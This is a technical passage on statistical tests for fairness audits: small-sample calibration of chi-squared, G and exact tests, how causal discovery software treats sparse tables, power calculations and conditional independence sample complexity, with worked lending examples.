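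The statistician Robert Tarone used this quantity in 1990 to improve the Bonferroni correction, which guards against false alarms in a series of tests by dividing the nominal level by the number of tests. Suppose an auditor tests ten branches separately. Eight have three applicants per group and three loans, and the other two have ten applicants per group and ten loans. Bonferroni's cut-off is 5% / 10 = 0.5%. But the tests at the eight smaller branches can never reject, so they can't cause a false alarm. Tarone's method leaves them out and divides by two, which gives a cut-off of 2.5%. If one of the larger branches gives eight loans to A and two to B, its p-value of 0.023 leads to a rejection under Tarone's cut-off but not under Bonferroni's.

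Combining branches also helps. Analysing two of the small branches together as strata gives a minimum attainable p-value of 0.005, which occurs if all six loans go to the same group. But five loans to A and one to B would give 0.095, so this audit has a size of only 0.5%.

### When chi-squared and G go wrong

Pearson's test and the G-test take their p-values from a smooth curve that fits well only when the counts are large. Kim and colleagues stress that neither test keeps its false alarm rate at the nominal level for every fair system, even when there is only one stratum. Tests for other kinds of data have similar problems. Pan, de Mathelin and Tansey (2026) write in *Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests* that the large-sample guarantees of many conditional independence tests can be inaccurate in small samples, even when the model behind the test is correct.

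The direction of the error depends on the test and on how common approvals are. The same enumeration for ten people per group gives these false alarm rates:

| Test | Lender approves 50% | Lender approves 20% | Lender approves 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Pearson's, with continuity correction | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Pearson's, no correction | 4.2% | 3.0% | 0.9% |
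| Mid-p | 4.2% | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| G-test | 5.2% | 8.7% | 5.0% |

The G-test does worst here because it is very sensitive to empty cells. If the lender makes only three loans to these twenty people, a fair process gives all three to one group 21% of the time. G is then 4.69, above the cut-off of 3.84, while Pearson's statistic is 3.53. StatsDirect's *R by C Contingency Table Analysis*, a manual page for a statistics program, calls G less reliable than chi-squared when numbers are small. Williams' correction, which divides G by a number slightly above 1, reduces it only to 4.01, so the test still rejects.

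The Handbook of Biological Statistics also mentions the continuity correction, but objects that it makes p-values too high in tests of independence. With ten people per group, the corrected Pearson test rejects the same tables as Fisher's. The correction suits someone who wants a p-value close to the exact one, but someone who wants a false alarm rate close to 5% will prefer the uncorrected test, whose rate is 4.2% rather than 1.3%.

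#### The rule of five

A common rule is to use the chi-squared approximation only if the expected counts are at least five. Tetrad's *Chi-Square Test*, a manual page for a causal discovery program, gives a version that requires this in most cells. The rule limits when the approximation is used but doesn't correct it. With ten people per group, every expected count reaches five only if exactly ten people get loans. An auditor who uses Pearson's test in that case and Fisher's in all others will get the same verdicts as one who always uses Fisher's, because with ten loans both tests reject only if the split is at least 8–2. The size is 1.3% either way. In the loan table, half the expected counts are 3.5, so the rule excludes Pearson's test, even though its false alarm rate there is only 4%. Excluding the G-test there would be more useful.

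#### Many thin strata

Modest errors in one table can add up over many. If twenty branches each have two applicants from A, two from B and one loan, each branch contributes 1.73 to G and 1.33 to Pearson's statistic, whichever group gets the loan, so the totals are always 34.5 and 26.7. The cut-off with twenty degrees of freedom is 31.4, so the G-test always rejects fairness and Pearson's test never does.

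If each branch makes two loans, Pearson's test instead rejects too often. A fair lender gives both loans to the same group in a third of branches on average, and each of these branches adds 4 to the statistic. Eight such branches are enough for a rejection, which happens in 34% of audits. Six are enough for the G-test, which rejects in 70% of audits.

The CMH test works much better with thin strata because it adds up the loans across branches before testing the total. In the twenty branches with one loan each, a fair lender gives A ten loans on average. The test rejects if A gets at least 15 or at most 5, which happens 4.1% of the time.

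Empty strata have the opposite effect on the omnibus tests. Kim and colleagues point out that they raise the usual cut-off even though they add nothing to the statistic. If the auditor of the forty applicants had defined ten more income bands that turned out to be empty, χ² would still be 3.96, but the cut-off would rise from 5.99 to 21.0. The test would then almost never reject, whether or not the system was fair.

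Some programs try to fix this by reducing the degrees of freedom. The R package pcalg has an option that subtracts one for every zero count, down to a minimum of one (Andri and Kalisch, *G square Test for (Conditional) Independence of Binary Variables*). This can subtract too much. Suppose the auditor also conditions on whether applicants have a job, and all forty do. There are now four strata, two of them empty, and the ordinary G-test has a p-value of 0.40. The empty strata contain eight zero counts, so the option reduces the degrees of freedom from four to one. The p-value becomes 0.044, so adding a column with the same entry for everyone has turned a non-rejection into a rejection.

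### What shuffling repairs

For the loan table, shuffling within bands lowers the G-test's false alarm rate from 11% to 4%. In the twenty branches with one loan each, every shuffle gives the same G, so the p-value is 1 and the previously certain false alarm no longer occurs. Empty strata no longer matter either, because they add nothing to the real or shuffled statistics.

Kim and colleagues credit Tsamardinos and Borboudakis with a warning about the large-sample versions of both tests. Tsamardinos and Borboudakis compared these versions with permutation tests on categorical data and found that only the permutation tests had a false alarm rate that matched the level the user had set. They also tried a shortcut that uses fewer shuffles to adjust the chi-squared curve. Its results were reasonably close to those of a full test with 5,000 shuffles, and it took 10 to 20 times as long as the large-sample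 test when samples were small. The bnlearn package offers this shortcut, which uses the shuffles to estimate the degrees of freedom.

The match is this close only when there are enough possible tables. With ten people per group in a single table, shuffling gives the same p-values as Fisher's test, so the size is again 1.3%.

A better-calibrated test doesn't necessarily give a better picture of which variables are related. Scutari and Brogini (2012), in *Bayesian Network Structure Learning with Permutation Tests*, drew samples of 200 to 5,000 cases from a known network of 37 variables and tried to recover its links. At every sample size, permutation tests produced networks that fitted the data and predicted new cases better than those from large-sample tests. Below 5,000 cases, however, their links were usually further from the true ones. Scutari and Brogini think the permutation tests missed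 the weakest links, but their measure of distance can't confirm this because it counts missing links, extra links and links in the wrong direction equally. If they are right, an auditor using a permutation test could miss a modest disparity, because it is a weak link.

The p-value formula also affects the false alarm rate. Scutari and Brogini print a formula that counts only shuffles whose statistic is strictly greater than the real one. This is harmless with continuous data, where ties hardly ever occur, but ties are common in a small table. For the forty applicants, A's total differs from 10 by exactly three in 8% of allocations and by more than three in 2%. Leaving out the ties lowers the p-value from 0.10 to 0.02, so the auditor would reject fairness. The test's false alarm rate would be 10%, double the nominal level.

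### What software records when a table is too sparse

Causal discovery programs infer from data which variables influence which. Many run thousands of conditional independence tests and draw the result as a graph, in which a link between two variables means that no test found them independent. If the variables include a protected attribute and a decision, a missing link between them looks like a finding of fairness. These programs often skip a test when the table is too sparse, but they still have to record a result for it.

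When there are too few cases for a reliable test, some programs assume independence and others assume dependence. In *The max-min hill-climbing Bayesian network structure learning algorithm*, Tsamardinos, Brown and Aliferis (2006) introduce MMHC, an algorithm that assumes independence unless there are at least five cases on average for each count in the table. They contrast it with the older PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, which begins with a link between every pair of variables and removes one only when a test finds independence. By their account, PC skips a test if there are fewer than ten cases per possible combination of values, which leaves the link in place and in effect treats the variables as dependent.

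The pcalg package also runs PC, but its test for binary data gives the opposite result. It assumes independence and issues a warning if there are fewer than ten cases per degree of freedom. pcalg's *disCItest* for variables with more than two values has the same default threshold.

These rules lead to different treatment of the same forty applicants:

| Rule | Conditioning on income band only | Conditioning on three yes-or-no variables |
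|---|---|---|
| MMHC, five cases per count | Needs 40 cases: test runs | Needs 160: independence |
| pcalg, ten cases per degree of freedom | Needs 20 cases: test runs | Needs 80: independence, with a warning |
| PC as Tsamardinos and colleagues describe it | Needs 80 cases: dependence | Needs 320: dependence |

Other software handles small samples less drastically or leaves the choice to the user. One version of the G-test in bnlearn "automatically favours independence" below five observations per parameter, according to bnlearn's *Conditional independence tests*, but the package also has permutation tests that need no such rule. Tetrad lets the user set the minimum count per cell, which is 1 by default, but its manual page doesn't specify the test's result when a table doesn't meet the minimum. Minitab, a general statistics program, doesn't report a p-value if any expected count is below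 one, according to its *Methods and formulas for Chi-Square Test for Association*.

Minitab's choice is the soundest for a fairness audit. When there is too little data to run a test, a program that assumes independence passes every system, fair or not, for a false alarm rate of zero, while one that assumes dependence flags them all, for a rate of 100%. Neither rate describes a test, because none was run. An auditor who draws a conclusion from such a graph should therefore check whether the program tested the link in question.

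PC's default also makes the verdict change back and forth as data accumulate. Tsamardinos and colleagues describe two variables with a real but weak relationship. With very few cases, PC can't run the test and keeps the link. With more cases, the test runs but fails to reject independence, so PC removes the link. With even more, the test rejects independence and PC keeps the link. A mildly unfair lender would be flagged, then cleared, then flagged again without changing its conduct. A protected attribute with many categories, such as detailed ethnicity, is especially affected by this default, because PC may be unable to run any test that involves it and will then link it to every other variable.

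MMHC avoids this by adding links only when it detects dependence, but with limited data it can still miss real links or include false ones. If a lender's approval rates differ between groups only because incomes differ, MMHC may detect the overall gap but have too few cases to condition on income, so the graph keeps a link between group and approval that conditioning would have removed.

In causal discovery, wrongly including a link is often less serious than wrongly excluding one. *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* (2024) notes that even basic algorithms such as PC can keep wrongly included links below 10% in simulations, but that wrongly excluded links are hard to avoid and cause most of the bias in later estimates of causal effects. It proposes equivalence tests, which require evidence before a link is removed. In a fairness audit, wrongly excluding the link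 between group and decision means passing an unfair system.

### False alarms from merged strata

An auditor with sparse tables may merge strata until the counts are large enough. Minitab similarly advises combining or omitting row or column categories when a table has small expected counts. But merging strata can make a well-calibrated test reject a system that is fair given the full variable.

Recall the second lender, who treats both groups alike within each income band but has a 20-point gap overall because more of A's applicants are in the higher band. An auditor who merges the two bands tests that overall gap. When a lender is fair within the original bands, the apparent disparity after merging two of them is

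If there are two bands and approval depends only on an applicant's band, A's approval rate minus B's equals (A's share in the higher band − B's share in the higher band) × (approval rate in the higher band − approval rate in the lower band).

For the second lender, this is (75% − 25%) × (80% − 40%), or 20 points.

More data make this kind of false alarm more likely. With 20 applicants per group and the same mix of incomes each time, Pearson's test on the merged data rejects in roughly 23% of audits. With 100 per group it rejects in about 85%, and with 200 per group in about 99%. A permutation test doesn't help, because its guarantee covers only independence within the strata the auditor used. Pan and colleagues make the more general point that a test can go wrong even in large samples when its model leaves out a real dependency.

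By the same formula, merging creates no apparent disparity if the groups have the same mix of incomes within the merged band, or if the lender approves both parts of the band at the same rate. Merging also does little harm when these differences are small. Suppose 55% of A and 45% of B are in the upper half of a merged band, and the lender approves 70% of the upper half and 50% of the lower. The apparent disparity is then 2 points, and with 200 applicants per group the false alarm rate is only slightly above 5%. Keeping the original bands would remove this disparity, but the test would have somewhat less power. The auditor knows each group's share in each band before looking at any decisions, and can use those shares to choose which bands to merge without being influenced by the result.

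## How large a disparity can a small audit miss?

An audit with 50 people per group will miss a 10-point gap in approval rates about five times out of six. The test's power depends on the approval rates, the gap between them and the number of people in each group, so an auditor can estimate it before collecting any data.

### The sample size formula

Take a lender that approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and an auditor who samples n people from each. The observed disparity varies from sample to sample around the true 10 points. The typical size of this variation is the standard error,

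SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the true approval rates. With 50 people per group, it is √(0.49 / 50), or 9.9 points.

A test at the 5% level rejects if the observed disparity is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 19.4 points here. The true gap is 10 points, so the observed gap has to exceed it by 9.4 points, or 0.95 standard errors. With a normal distribution that happens 17% of the time, so the power is 17%. If the test rejects, the observed gap is at least 1.9 times the true one.

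The usual target is 80% power. A normal variable lands no more than 0.84 standard errors below its average 80% of the time, so the true gap has to lie 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off. That makes it 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors in total. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

n per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80. For rates of 50% and 40%, this is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385 people per group. Because the formula squares the gap, a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

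The table shows what audits of different sizes can detect when one group's approval rate is as far above 50% as the other's is below it.

| People per group | Power against a 10-point gap | Gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 41 points |
| 50 | 17% | 27 points |
| 100 | 30% | 19 points |
| 200 | 52% | 14 points |
| 500 | 89% | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 99% | 6 points |

The audit of the forty loan applicants is in the first row. Ignoring the income bands, the lender approved 65% of group A and 35% of group B. If those were the true rates, the standard error would be 15.1 points and the cut-off 29.6 points, just below the true gap of 30. The power, or chance of detecting the disparity, would be 51%. The conditional exact test within income bands had a power of 41%, so the formula somewhat overstates the power of exact tests.

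### Unequal groups

When the groups differ in size, each has its own term in the standard error:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

The smaller group contributes most of the error in the estimated difference between approval rates. If decisions are equally variable in both groups, sampling 10 people from a minority and 90 from the majority gives the same precision as sampling 18 from each. Increasing the majority sample from 90 to 90,000 improves this only to the equivalent of 20 from each, so an auditor with ten minority records gains very little from adding more majority records.

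An auditor who can choose whom to sample should do better than this. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂) as the best share for group 1 when the total sample size is fixed, where σ is the standard deviation of a single observation in each group. For approval rates of 50% and 10%, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so 62.5% of the sample should come from the first group. An even split needs only about 6% more people for the same precision. Sampling at random from a population in which one group is rare increases the required sample size much more.

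### Rare outcomes and scarce labels

Rare outcomes also require large samples. If one group's rate is four fifths of the other's, detecting the difference takes 385 people per group when the rates are 40% and 50%, about 3,200 when they are 8% and 10%, and about 35,000 when they are 0.8% and 1%. Outcomes with a 1% rate vary less than outcomes with a 50% rate, but as rates fall, the gap between the groups shrinks faster than the variability does.

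Some fairness criteria use only part of the sample. A comparison of true positive rates uses only actual positives, such as applicants who would repay or patients who turn out to be ill. Telling a rate of 50% from one of 40% still takes 385 actual positives per group, so if 20% of people are positive, an auditor has to sample 1,925 people per group. Detecting the same difference in false positive rates would take 481 people per group, because 80% of the sample would count. Predictive parity uses only people who received a favourable decision, so a lender that approves few applicants has little data for testing it.

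*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulated a model with a true positive rate of 85% in a large reference group and 70% in smaller groups. With five actual positives in a small group, a likelihood ratio test detected the 15-point gap about 9% of the time. Detection rose to 52% with 30 actual positives and 95% with 120. The standard error formula predicts 11%, 43% and 95%, which is accurate enough for planning.

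Real audits often have about as few positives as the smaller groups in that simulation. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), which studies how numerical settings affect fairness audits, compares true positive rates by race for a model that predicts hospital readmission. The two smallest groups had 43 and 31 readmitted cases. By the formula, a test comparing those two groups has 80% power only if the gap is at least about 31 percentage points. The real minimum is larger, because the cases came from only 38 and 24 patients, and several stays by one patient carry less information than stays by different people.

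Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, calculated similar limits for a simulated clinical audit of 16 diseases and 15 patient characteristics. They defined the disparity as the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and based each limit on the number of positives in the smallest group. For age, that group had 30 positives on average, so the limit for 80% power was 33 points. The average disparity was 11 points, and the audit found no significant age disparity for any of the 16 diseases. For combinations of race and insurance, the smallest group had three positives and the limit was 102 points, above the maximum possible disparity of 100 points.

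These limits are only a rough guide, because the calculation assumes both groups are the size of the smaller one, while the significance tests pooled three simulated sets of patients. For disability, the audit found a significant disparity in all 16 diseases, even though the average disparity was 9.5 points, well below the calculated limit of 17.

### The census income example

Singh and colleagues put these considerations into one formula. For the best split between two groups, the total sample size is

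n = 7.85 × (σ₁ + σ₂)² / gap².

The variance σ² depends on the criterion:

| Rate compared | Variance in each group |
|---|---|
| Approval rate | rate × (1 − rate) |
| True positive rate | rate × (1 − rate) / share of actual positives |
| False positive rate | rate × (1 − rate) / share of actual negatives |

One model uses American census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It predicted a high income for 44% of white people and 35% of Black people. According to the formula, detecting that 9-point gap takes 855 people, split almost evenly between the two groups. But only 7% of the people in the data were Black, so an auditor who sampled at random would need about 3,350 people to have the same chance of detecting the gap.

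The true positive rates were 79% for white people and 68% for Black people. Detecting this gap takes 1,379 people, about 1.6 times as many as for demographic parity, because the comparison uses only actual high earners. It needs about 500 of them, and they were little more than a third of the people in the data. The gap in true positive rates was also larger than the gap in positive predictions, which made it easier to detect. If the two gaps had been equal, comparing true positive rates would have taken more than twice as many people as testing demographic parity.

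The same model's negative predictive value (the share of negative predictions that were correct) differed by 0.3 points, and detecting that gap would take 846,671 people. A gap this small would rarely justify an audit of that size. Singh and colleagues used the gaps in their data only to illustrate the formula. An auditor planning a study would do better to enter the smallest gap that would matter into the formula, and to estimate the rates from earlier data or a small pilot sample.

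An auditor who tolerates some disparity needs more people, because the formula then uses the gap minus the tolerance. Showing that a true gap of 10 points exceeds a tolerance of 5 takes about four times as many people as showing that it exceeds zero. Showing that a gap is smaller than the tolerance requires a different test with its own sample size. The published figures are slightly cautious because Singh and colleagues look for disadvantage in one direction but use the two-sided cut-off of 1.96. With the one-sided 5% cut-off of 1.64, every sample size would be 21% smaller.

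### A test that adapts to group size

Small groups are unavoidable when an audit covers combinations of characteristics. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women. Of these, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic.

Many auditors flag any disparity above a fixed threshold, such as 10 percentage points, whether it comes from ten people or 10,000. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the threshold with a test that compares each group's approval rate with everyone else's and uses a different method for small groups.

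For large groups they use a Wald test, which divides the observed disparity by its estimated standard error and rejects if the result is above 1.96 or below -1.96. They estimate the standard error by putting the observed rates into the formula for unequal groups. The estimate fails when everyone in a small group receives the same decision, because the observed rate is then 0% or 100% and the group's term in the formula is zero.

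One of their examples comes from Adult, a standard set of census income data. The dataset contained two girls under 18 in the race category "Other", and the model predicted a low income for both. The Wald method gave a 95% confidence interval for the disparity from −20.4 to −19.2 points. This interval is far too narrow for a group of two because it includes only the uncertainty about everyone else. Bootstrapping, which resamples the data to estimate uncertainty, gave the same interval.

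For small groups they use a Bayesian test instead:

1. Count the approvals and refusals in the group and among everyone else, which gives four numbers.
2. Add one to each number. This represents a flat prior, which treats all combinations of the four underlying probabilities as equally likely before the data come in.
3. Draw a set of four probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution with those numbers as parameters, and calculate the disparity they imply.
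4. Repeat step 3 many times and take the middle 95% of the disparities as the credible interval.
5. Reject fairness if the interval excludes zero.

For the two girls, this gives an interval from −19.0 to +48.8 points, which makes it plain that the data settle almost nothing.

The full procedure uses the Wald test only if all four counts are at least 30. In the loan table, ignoring the income bands, the counts are 13, 7, 7 and 13, so the Bayesian test applies. It puts the probability that group B's true approval rate is higher than group A's at 3.1%. This is above the 2.5% cutoff, so the test does not reject fairness. The Wald test would have rejected it, with a p-value of 0.047.

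#### Benchmark results

Ferrara and colleagues tried their procedure on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants used to predict reoffending. They split each dataset at random into training and test data 20 times, trained a standard classifier each time, and audited every group defined by race, age, sex or a combination of these.

Judged by the test, the fixed 10-point threshold erred in both directions. It flagged small groups whose intervals were too wide to exclude zero, and it passed large groups whose disparities were below 10 points but clearly distinguishable from chance. In one small COMPAS group, the threshold flagged a violation in roughly half the splits, while the test returned the same result in all of them. This consistency is weak evidence for the test, because a test with almost no power will also return the same result every time. The true disparity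 for each group is unknown in both benchmarks, so the comparison can't show which results were right.

They also tried a previously proposed measure that multiplies each disparity by the group's share of the population. No single threshold on this measure separated the groups their test flagged from the others. The measure also makes severe disparities in small groups look minor.

When they compared true positive rates instead of approval rates, the intervals were wider because fewer people counted.

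#### The switch at 30

The choice of 30 follows a common rule of thumb. To check it, they varied the switching point and counted the violations the procedure found in Adult across all groups and splits. It found 1,159 with a switch at 1 and 1,118 with a switch at 5. For switches from 10 to 1,000, the total stayed between 1,096 and 1,098. The switching point therefore matters little once it reaches about 10, and an auditor could use the Bayesian test for groups of every size and reach nearly the same verdicts.

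Thirty people in total would be a much weaker requirement than 30 in each of the four cells. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of language models with known success rates. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bayesian intervals and the older Wilson intervals came close to their intended coverage with far fewer questions. Many of the simulated rates were near 0% or 100%, where the normal approximation is least accurate. The rule of 30 per cell gives some protection against this because it requires the Bayesian test for any group with few approvals or few refusals.

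### Resolution limits

Some groups are too small for any result to establish a disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculate the minimum size for different refusal rates. If a lender refuses 90% of the population, the smallest group their test can find disadvantaged has 35 members, and all of them must have been refused.

A fair lender that refuses 90% of applicants would often refuse everyone in a small group. It would refuse all of ten people 35% of the time and all of twenty people 12% of the time. A two-sided test at the 5% level allows 2.5% for each direction, and the chance falls to about that level only at around 35 people. In the Bayesian test, the flat prior acts like one extra refusal, so a group of n people must satisfy 0.9^(n + 1) < 0.025, which first holds at n = 35. An exact binomial test without a prior would need 36 people.

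The same calculation gives the limit for other refusal rates, if the comparison group is very large:

| Share of population refused | Smallest group that can be found disadvantaged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 70% | 10 |
| 80% | 16 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 95% | 71 |
| 99% | 367 |

In groups above the limit, the test can detect a disparity even if the lender doesn't refuse every member. In a group of ten, this takes six refusals if the lender refuses 30% of the population, eight if it refuses 40%, and nine if it refuses 50%.

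Small audits are most limited where favourable decisions are scarce, as in selective hiring or university admissions. If an employer rejects 95% of applicants, an auditor can't establish that it disadvantaged a group of 60 applicants, even if it rejected all of them.

The resolution limit marks the point at which an audit can detect a disparity at all. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes it as the smallest detectable disparity for a given group size, which is too generous if "detectable" means that an audit would probably detect it. Suppose a lender refuses 90% of the population but 97% of one group, whose members are therefore less than a third as likely to get a loan. With 35 members, the test detects the disparity only if the lender refuses all of them, which happens 34% of the time.

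### Does the Bayesian test solve the small-sample problem?

The Bayesian test largely corrects the false precision of the Wald test. With ten people per group and a fair lender that approves half of all applicants, the Wald test wrongly rejects fairness 8.8% of the time and the Bayesian test 4.2%. The difference between tests can be much larger for individual groups. In the Adult data, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* compared the Wald statistic with a likelihood ratio statistic that doesn't depend on an estimated standard error. Among groups with fewer than ten actual positives, the most extreme tenth had Wald statistics roughly forty times as large as their likelihood ratio statistics.

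Ferrara and colleagues describe their credible intervals as calibrated for any sample size, which is true on average if the true rates vary as the flat prior assumes, but not for every lender. Suppose a fair lender refuses 90% of a large population, and a group consists of one person. If that person gets a loan, the credible interval for the group's approval rate starts at 16%, above the lender's overall rate of 10%, so the test finds an unfair advantage. This false alarm happens 10% of the time, twice the nominal level. For a group of ten and a refusal rate of 30%, the false alarm rate is 7.6%.

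The Bayesian test has no more power than a conventional test with a similar false alarm rate. With ten people in each of two groups, it rejects the same tables as Pearson's chi-squared test without a continuity correction, so the two tests have equal power against every possible disparity. The Bayesian test's advantage is in reporting, because a wide interval shows how uncertain the size of the disparity remains. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a small group without a significant disparity as unresolved, and reporting the raw disparity, the interval and the power.

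A Bayesian auditor can get a more precise estimate for a small group by adding information through the prior. Ferrara and colleagues tried priors based on how often each group had high incomes in the training data. For the two girls in Adult, the strongest of these priors narrowed the interval from 68 points wide to about 20 (−19.5 to 0.0). The group still had only two members, so the extra precision came from the prior, and the narrower interval partly reflects incomes in the training data rather than the model's behavior.

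Herlihy and colleagues instead borrow information from related groups. To estimate a model's performance for Hispanic women over 80, their regression also uses data on other women, other Hispanic patients and other patients over 80. It allows for effects specific to the combination but shrinks them towards zero unless the data support them. In their experiments, this gave considerably more accurate estimates than analysing each group separately, especially for the smallest groups. But the estimates are somewhat biased, most of all for a group that the system treats much worse than its component characteristics would suggest. With six patients in such a group, the regression would pull its estimate towards those of related groups that the system treats better.

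## Why does conditioning on more variables cost so much power?

Most of the power figures so far came from comparing two groups in a single table. An auditor who conditions on income, employment and credit history compares people only within strata, and many strata don't contain both groups. Only informative strata, those with both groups and both outcomes, contribute to the test.

### A hundred people in fifty pairs

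Suppose 100 applicants fall into 50 strata of two. Half the applicants belong to each group, and a fair lender approves half of them. A stratum is informative only if its two applicants belong to different groups and get different decisions. Each of these happens half the time, so only a quarter of the strata, about a dozen pairs, are informative. The other 75 or so applicants add no evidence.

In each informative pair, one member got a loan and the other didn't. If the lender is fair, the member of A has a 50% chance of being the one who got it. With 12 such pairs, the exact test rejects fairness only if the split is at least 10–2 (p = 0.039). A 9–3 split gives a p-value of 0.15.

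If the lender approves 65% of A and 35% of B in every stratum, the exact test on the pairs detects this 30-point gap in about 44% of audits. Fisher's test on the same 100 people without strata would detect it in a little over 80%.

Much of this loss comes from pairs whose members belong to the same group. If the auditor could choose the applicants so that every pair had one member of each group, about 27 pairs would be informative and the power would be nearly 80%, but an auditor working from existing records usually can't do this.

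### Each stratum costs one person

The variance in the CMH test measures how much evidence a stratum can provide. If A's share of applicants is a and the approval rate is p, the expected variance in a stratum of N people is

a(1 − a) × p(1 − p) × (N − 1).

If a and p are the same in every stratum, the total is proportional to the number of people minus the number of occupied strata. Each occupied stratum therefore reduces the total by as much as losing one person would. The test loses a tenth of the evidence when each stratum has ten people and half when each has two, and a person alone in a stratum contributes nothing.

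Omnibus tests lose much more. The table shows approximate power against the same 30-point gap when 100 people are divided in different ways.

| Strata | People in each | CMH test | Chi-squared test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 85% | 85% |
| 4 | 25 | 84% | 64% |
| 10 | 10 | 81% | 44% |
| 50 | 2 | 53% | 0% |

The disparity adds eight or nine to the chi-squared statistic on average, whether there is one stratum or ten. Chance adds about one per stratum, so the cut-off rises from 3.84 with one stratum to 18.3 with ten. The CMH test's cut-off stays at 3.84 however many strata there are.

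The chi-squared test can't work when each stratum contains only two applicants, even with shuffling, because every informative pair adds exactly 2 to the statistic no matter which applicant got the loan.

### How strata multiply

The number of strata is the product of the numbers of categories. Suppose an auditor has 200 applicants, spread evenly over all combinations, and adds one variable at a time:

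| Variable added | Strata | Occupied strata | People left after paying one per stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (5 bands) | 5 | 5 | 195 |
| Credit score (4 bands) | 20 | 20 | 180 |
| Employment (3 types) | 60 | 58 | 142 |
| Region (4) | 240 | 136 | 64 |
| First loan or not | 480 | 164 | 36 |

With 240 strata, 87 of the 200 applicants are alone in theirs. Averin and colleagues note that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of conditioning variables, so the tables become too sparse long before the computation becomes difficult. An even spread of applicants across strata is the worst case. Real applicants cluster in common combinations, so they occupy fewer strata and more of them can be compared.

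The table also understates the loss of power because it assumes that both groups are equally common in every stratum. If A makes up 90% of the people in half the strata and 10% in the other half, a(1 − a) falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and 64% of the evidence is lost even if every stratum is large. Such imbalance is common in fairness audits. Auditors condition on income because the groups' incomes differ, and the more they differ, the fewer people in one group have counterparts with similar incomes in the other.

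Conditioning can also increase power. Suppose a lender approves about 90% of a higher income band and 10% of a lower one, both groups have the same mix of incomes, and group B's approval rate is 10 points lower in each band. Without conditioning on income band, a test needs 389 people per group for 80% power, by the two-group formula. Decisions vary much less within the bands, so a test that conditions on them needs only 137 per group. Conditioning therefore reduces power little, if at all, when the variable has few categories, predicts the decision well and is only weakly related to group.

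### How many observations does any test need?

These calculations assumed the same disparity in every stratum. An omnibus test also has to detect disparities that exist in only a few strata or change direction between them. Theorists measure the difficulty of that task by its sample complexity, the number of observations the best possible test needs to keep its rates of false alarms and misses below fixed limits, whatever the true distribution.

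No test can reliably find arbitrarily small disparities, so the test only has to distinguish conditionally independent distributions from those at least a minimum distance, ε, away from all of them. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. With equally sized groups and a 50% approval rate, a gap of 30 points in every stratum corresponds to a distance of about 0.15.

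Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how this number grows when the test has to be right at least two thirds of the time. For two groups, two outcomes and d strata, it is

max( √d / ε², min( d^(7/8) / ε, d^(6/7) / ε^(8/7) ) ),

multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The formula therefore can't tell an auditor how many records to collect, but it shows how quickly the requirement grows.

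Which term matters depends on how full the strata are:

- **√d / ε²** applies when most strata contain many people. Halving the disparity quadruples the sample, as it does when comparing two groups in one table. The factor √d is the price of not knowing where the disparity is or which way it runs, because the combined noise from d strata grows like √d.
- **d^(7/8) / ε** applies when there are more people than strata but the disparity may be concentrated in strata with very few people. The requirement is now almost proportional to the number of strata.
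- **d^(6/7) / ε^(8/7)** applies when there are fewer people than strata. Testing is still possible, because some strata will contain several people by chance.

At a distance of 0.15, ignoring constants, increasing the number of strata from 10 to 100 roughly triples the required sample. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the sample by about six, and from 1,000 to 10,000 by more than seven.

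### Why no test can do better

Canonne and colleagues also proved that no test can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses pairs of situations, one fair and one unfair, that look identical in any stratum with three or fewer people. The following two lenders fit their recipe:

| Lender | Share of strata | A's share of applicants | Approval rate for A | Approval rate for B |
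|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1/2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fair | 1/2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Unfair | 3/4 | 50% | 52% | 48% |
| Unfair | 1/8 | 70% | 66% | 80% |
| Unfair | 1/8 | 30% | 20% | 34% |

Suppose an auditor sees three people from each stratum and doesn't know which kind of stratum they come from. Each combination of groups and decisions has the same probability under the fair lender as under the unfair one. For example, the chance that all three people are members of A with loans is 2.54% under either lender. The probabilities start to differ only when the auditor sees a fourth person from each stratum. The chance that all four are members of A with loans is 0.87% under the fair lender and 0.90% under the unfair one.

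The CMH test can't distinguish these lenders even with more people per stratum. A's small advantage in most strata cancels out B's larger advantage in the others, so the expected total is the same as it would be if decisions were fair.

The unusual exponents in the formula come from counting strata with at least four people. In the hardest cases, the strata that might reveal unfairness each hold only about ε/d of the population. With n observations, about d × (nε/d)⁴ of them contain at least four people. Fuller strata with fair decisions add noise, which is about √n if there are fewer people than strata (n < d) and √d otherwise. Setting this count equal to the noise and solving for n gives d^(6/7) / ε^(8/7) in the first case and d^(7/8) / ε in the second.

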